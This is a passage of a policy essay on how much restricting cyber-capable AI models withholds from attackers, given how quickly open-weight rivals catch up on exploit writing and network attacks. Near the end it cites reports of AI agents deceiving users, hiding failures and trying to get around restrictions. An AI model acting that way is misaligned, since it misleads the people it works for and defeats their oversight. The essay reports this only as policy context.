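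Another of their examples is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have outperformed people at some kinds of bug-hunting for years, and anyone can download one. Defenders have benefited a great deal, partly because they have better access to their own systems than attackers do. Fuzzers are a good comparison for AI models that search for flaws, but a fuzzer doesn't turn a crash into a working attack or move through a company's network by itself. Those are the skills that Anthropic and OpenAI have been most reluctant to sell to everyone.

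Kapoor and Narayanan concede that restricting access "might be helpful in the short run", and that voluntary testing before a release could give defenders more time. They disagree with Toner less than one might expect, since all three accept a short delay and want people to use it for repairs and preparation. Kapoor and Narayanan worry more than Toner does that governments will only restrict access, because ordering a few companies to do something is much easier than getting agencies, Congress and thousands of hospitals to work together. They also warn that a country relying on restrictions alone would suffer more when somebody found a much cheaper way to train models.

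According to the Reuters report in The Standard, Zhipu argues that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, instead of a few closed providers controlling them. Zhipu has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells a competing model. But small testing firms and maintainers did wait for access to Mythos, and GLM-5.3 gave them an alternative.

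### Tasks where a few months decide the outcome

Two models 5 points apart on a general index can differ completely on one task. Kimi K3 trailed the restricted models by perhaps three to five months on a simulated network. But on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, it never ran its own code on the target, which the best models could do for about half of the flaws. The restriction therefore withheld that skill entirely from somebody who needed it in July.

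Speed can also matter. In Zhipu's own tests, Mythos 5 completed 181 attack-development tasks in two hours, and GLM-5.3 completed 130 in six hours. A defender approved to use Mythos 5 could therefore confirm and repair the worst flaws before an attacker with GLM-5.3 reached them.

The difference in exploit writing lasted only until GLM-5.3 appeared, four weeks after Kimi K3, and nearly matched Mythos Preview. Attackers can make up for a low success rate by trying again. GLM-5.3's success rate in Anthropic's tests was 12 percent, compared with 14 percent for Mythos Preview. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 72 percent for GLM-5.3 and 78 percent for Mythos Preview. Real attempts aren't independent, since some flaws are much harder to exploit than others, but repetition still narrows the gap on any flaw that the weaker model can sometimes exploit.

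A restriction withholds much more when the open model can't do a task at all than when it can do the task cheaply but unreliably.

### Hardware and skill

Using a model takes more than downloading it. Kimi K3 needs several expensive servers, and professional researchers guided GLM-5.3 in Anthropic's most striking experiments. A teenager with a laptop is therefore further behind than L suggests, perhaps much further.

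Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, describes an underground economy of organised criminals, with payment services, markets for attack tools, and brokers who sell access to networks. He writes that no single task holds most of this economy back, but that a private AI agent could help with many tasks at once, including breaking into a victim's network, staying there and spreading further. In such an economy, one group could run the model on its own servers and sell the service to others, who would not need the hardware or much of the skill.

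Saxe was writing about GLM-5.2, which is weaker than Mythos Preview. But a criminal can use it without being monitored, an advantage that test scores don't measure.

The price is unlikely to deter these groups. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), GLM-5.2 costs roughly half as much to run as the closed models it competes with. The need for hardware and skill probably hinders lone beginners most and states hardly at all.

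### When the restricted model makes a jump

A sudden advance can lengthen the lag, L. If a restricted model gained 10 points on Epoch's index in one release, which is eight months of progress at the usual rate, open-weight developers who continued at that rate would fall eight months further behind. Restricting that model would withhold much more than the usual lag suggests.

Some people expect American developers to keep making advances that others can't match. Pukar Hamal, the head of SecurityPal AI, told Axios in June that China lacked the advanced chips and the data for a competitive frontier model.

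GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview's jump in exploit writing. Zhipu says it achieved this by further training GLM-5.2's base model on longer and more varied tasks. If so, Zhipu didn't need another of the largest, most expensive training runs, which controls on chips and rented computing are best suited to slowing.

Closed models have kept a longer lead in attacks with many dependent steps than in finding flaws. GPT-6 Astra did far better than GLM-5.3 at such attacks in similar but not identical tests. A developer that wanted to restrict only what it could withhold would do better to focus on this ability than on finding flaws.

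A rival may also catch up by surrounding a weaker model with good software. The security company Aisle claimed in June that its system outperformed Mythos in several tests. The Chinese company 360 made a similar claim that month for Tulongfeng, which combines AI models with security data and automated tools. Nobody had independently verified 360's claim, and both companies have products to sell. But software that gives a model the right tools and checks its answers can plausibly improve its results, in which case tests of models alone would overstate L.

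### Which models the lag refers to

An evaluator who compares open-weight models with closed models sold to the public may underestimate how far open-weight models trail restricted ones. If approved customers got each model three months before the public, and open-weight models trailed the public models by four months, they would trail the restricted models by seven months.

This is a sound objection to careless use of the figures, but the most relevant ones already include restricted models, so they don't need to be lengthened. The interval from Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3 starts with a restricted model, and CAISI's estimate that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind also includes models that only vetted customers could use. The objection will matter more if developers start keeping their best models restricted for longer, or selling the public much weaker versions.

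### Making the lag longer

The calculation so far treats D and L as independent, but a restriction may lengthen L by keeping open-weight developers from collecting the model's answers, which slows the distillation that helps them catch up. Suppose a six-month wait raises L from 4 months to 5. The restriction then withholds 6.25 points instead of 5, and only the sixth month adds nothing.

It is hard to tell whether this has happened, especially since Zhipu could use other American models when Fable's safeguards hindered it. Anthropic strengthened its defences only in the autumn, too late to have had much effect on the open-weight models released so far.

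A more direct way to lengthen L is to stop people from publishing the weights of the most capable models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes three tiers. Anyone could use deliberately limited models for learning, registered users could use stronger ones for research, and only vetted organisations could use frontier models, whose weights would not be published. Independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, would decide which tier a model belongs in. Toh and Jain accept that people would still misuse some models. Like Shevlane, they mainly want developers to keep the controls they would lose by publishing the weights.

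The proposal would stop L from limiting what a restriction can withhold only if every capable developer obeyed. Toh and Jain suggest an international standards body like the one that publishes the internet's technical protocols. Engineers follow those protocols largely because their equipment otherwise wouldn't work with anyone else's. A developer that wants users has no similar reason to keep its weights private. A government could force it to, which is the escalation Kapoor and Narayanan fear.

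### Customers who go elsewhere

Restrictions can also shorten the lag by sending customers to the substitute's developers. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 on 12 June, and Zhipu released GLM-5.2 four days later. The South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* reported that the shutdown had raised doubts about the reliability of American AI and created an opening for Chinese competitors.

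The timing was lucky for Zhipu, and many customers probably returned when Fable came back on 1 July. But a company that has rewritten its software for another model has less reason to switch back, particularly if it thinks the US government might repeat the order. Its payments then help fund the competitor's next model. Some companies will run GLM-5.2's weights themselves and pay Zhipu nothing, but Anthropic still loses the sale.

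This effect is probably small for Mythos, which Anthropic never offered to most customers. It could be much larger for a general model like Fable or Sol. A seller that restricts only the model's cyber functions gives far fewer people a reason to leave.

Not every refused customer will accept the substitute. A bank may have a policy against Chinese models or need months to test one, and it has some reason to be careful. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, Reuters found at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents running on Chinese models deceived users, hid failures or tried to get around restrictions. If the bank won't use an open-weight model at all, its disadvantage is D, however small L is. In the example with a six-month wait and a four-month lag, the bank is 7.5 points behind, while a criminal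 gang without that policy is only 5 points behind. During the last two months of the wait, the restriction still keeps the better model from the bank, although it no longer withholds anything from the gang.
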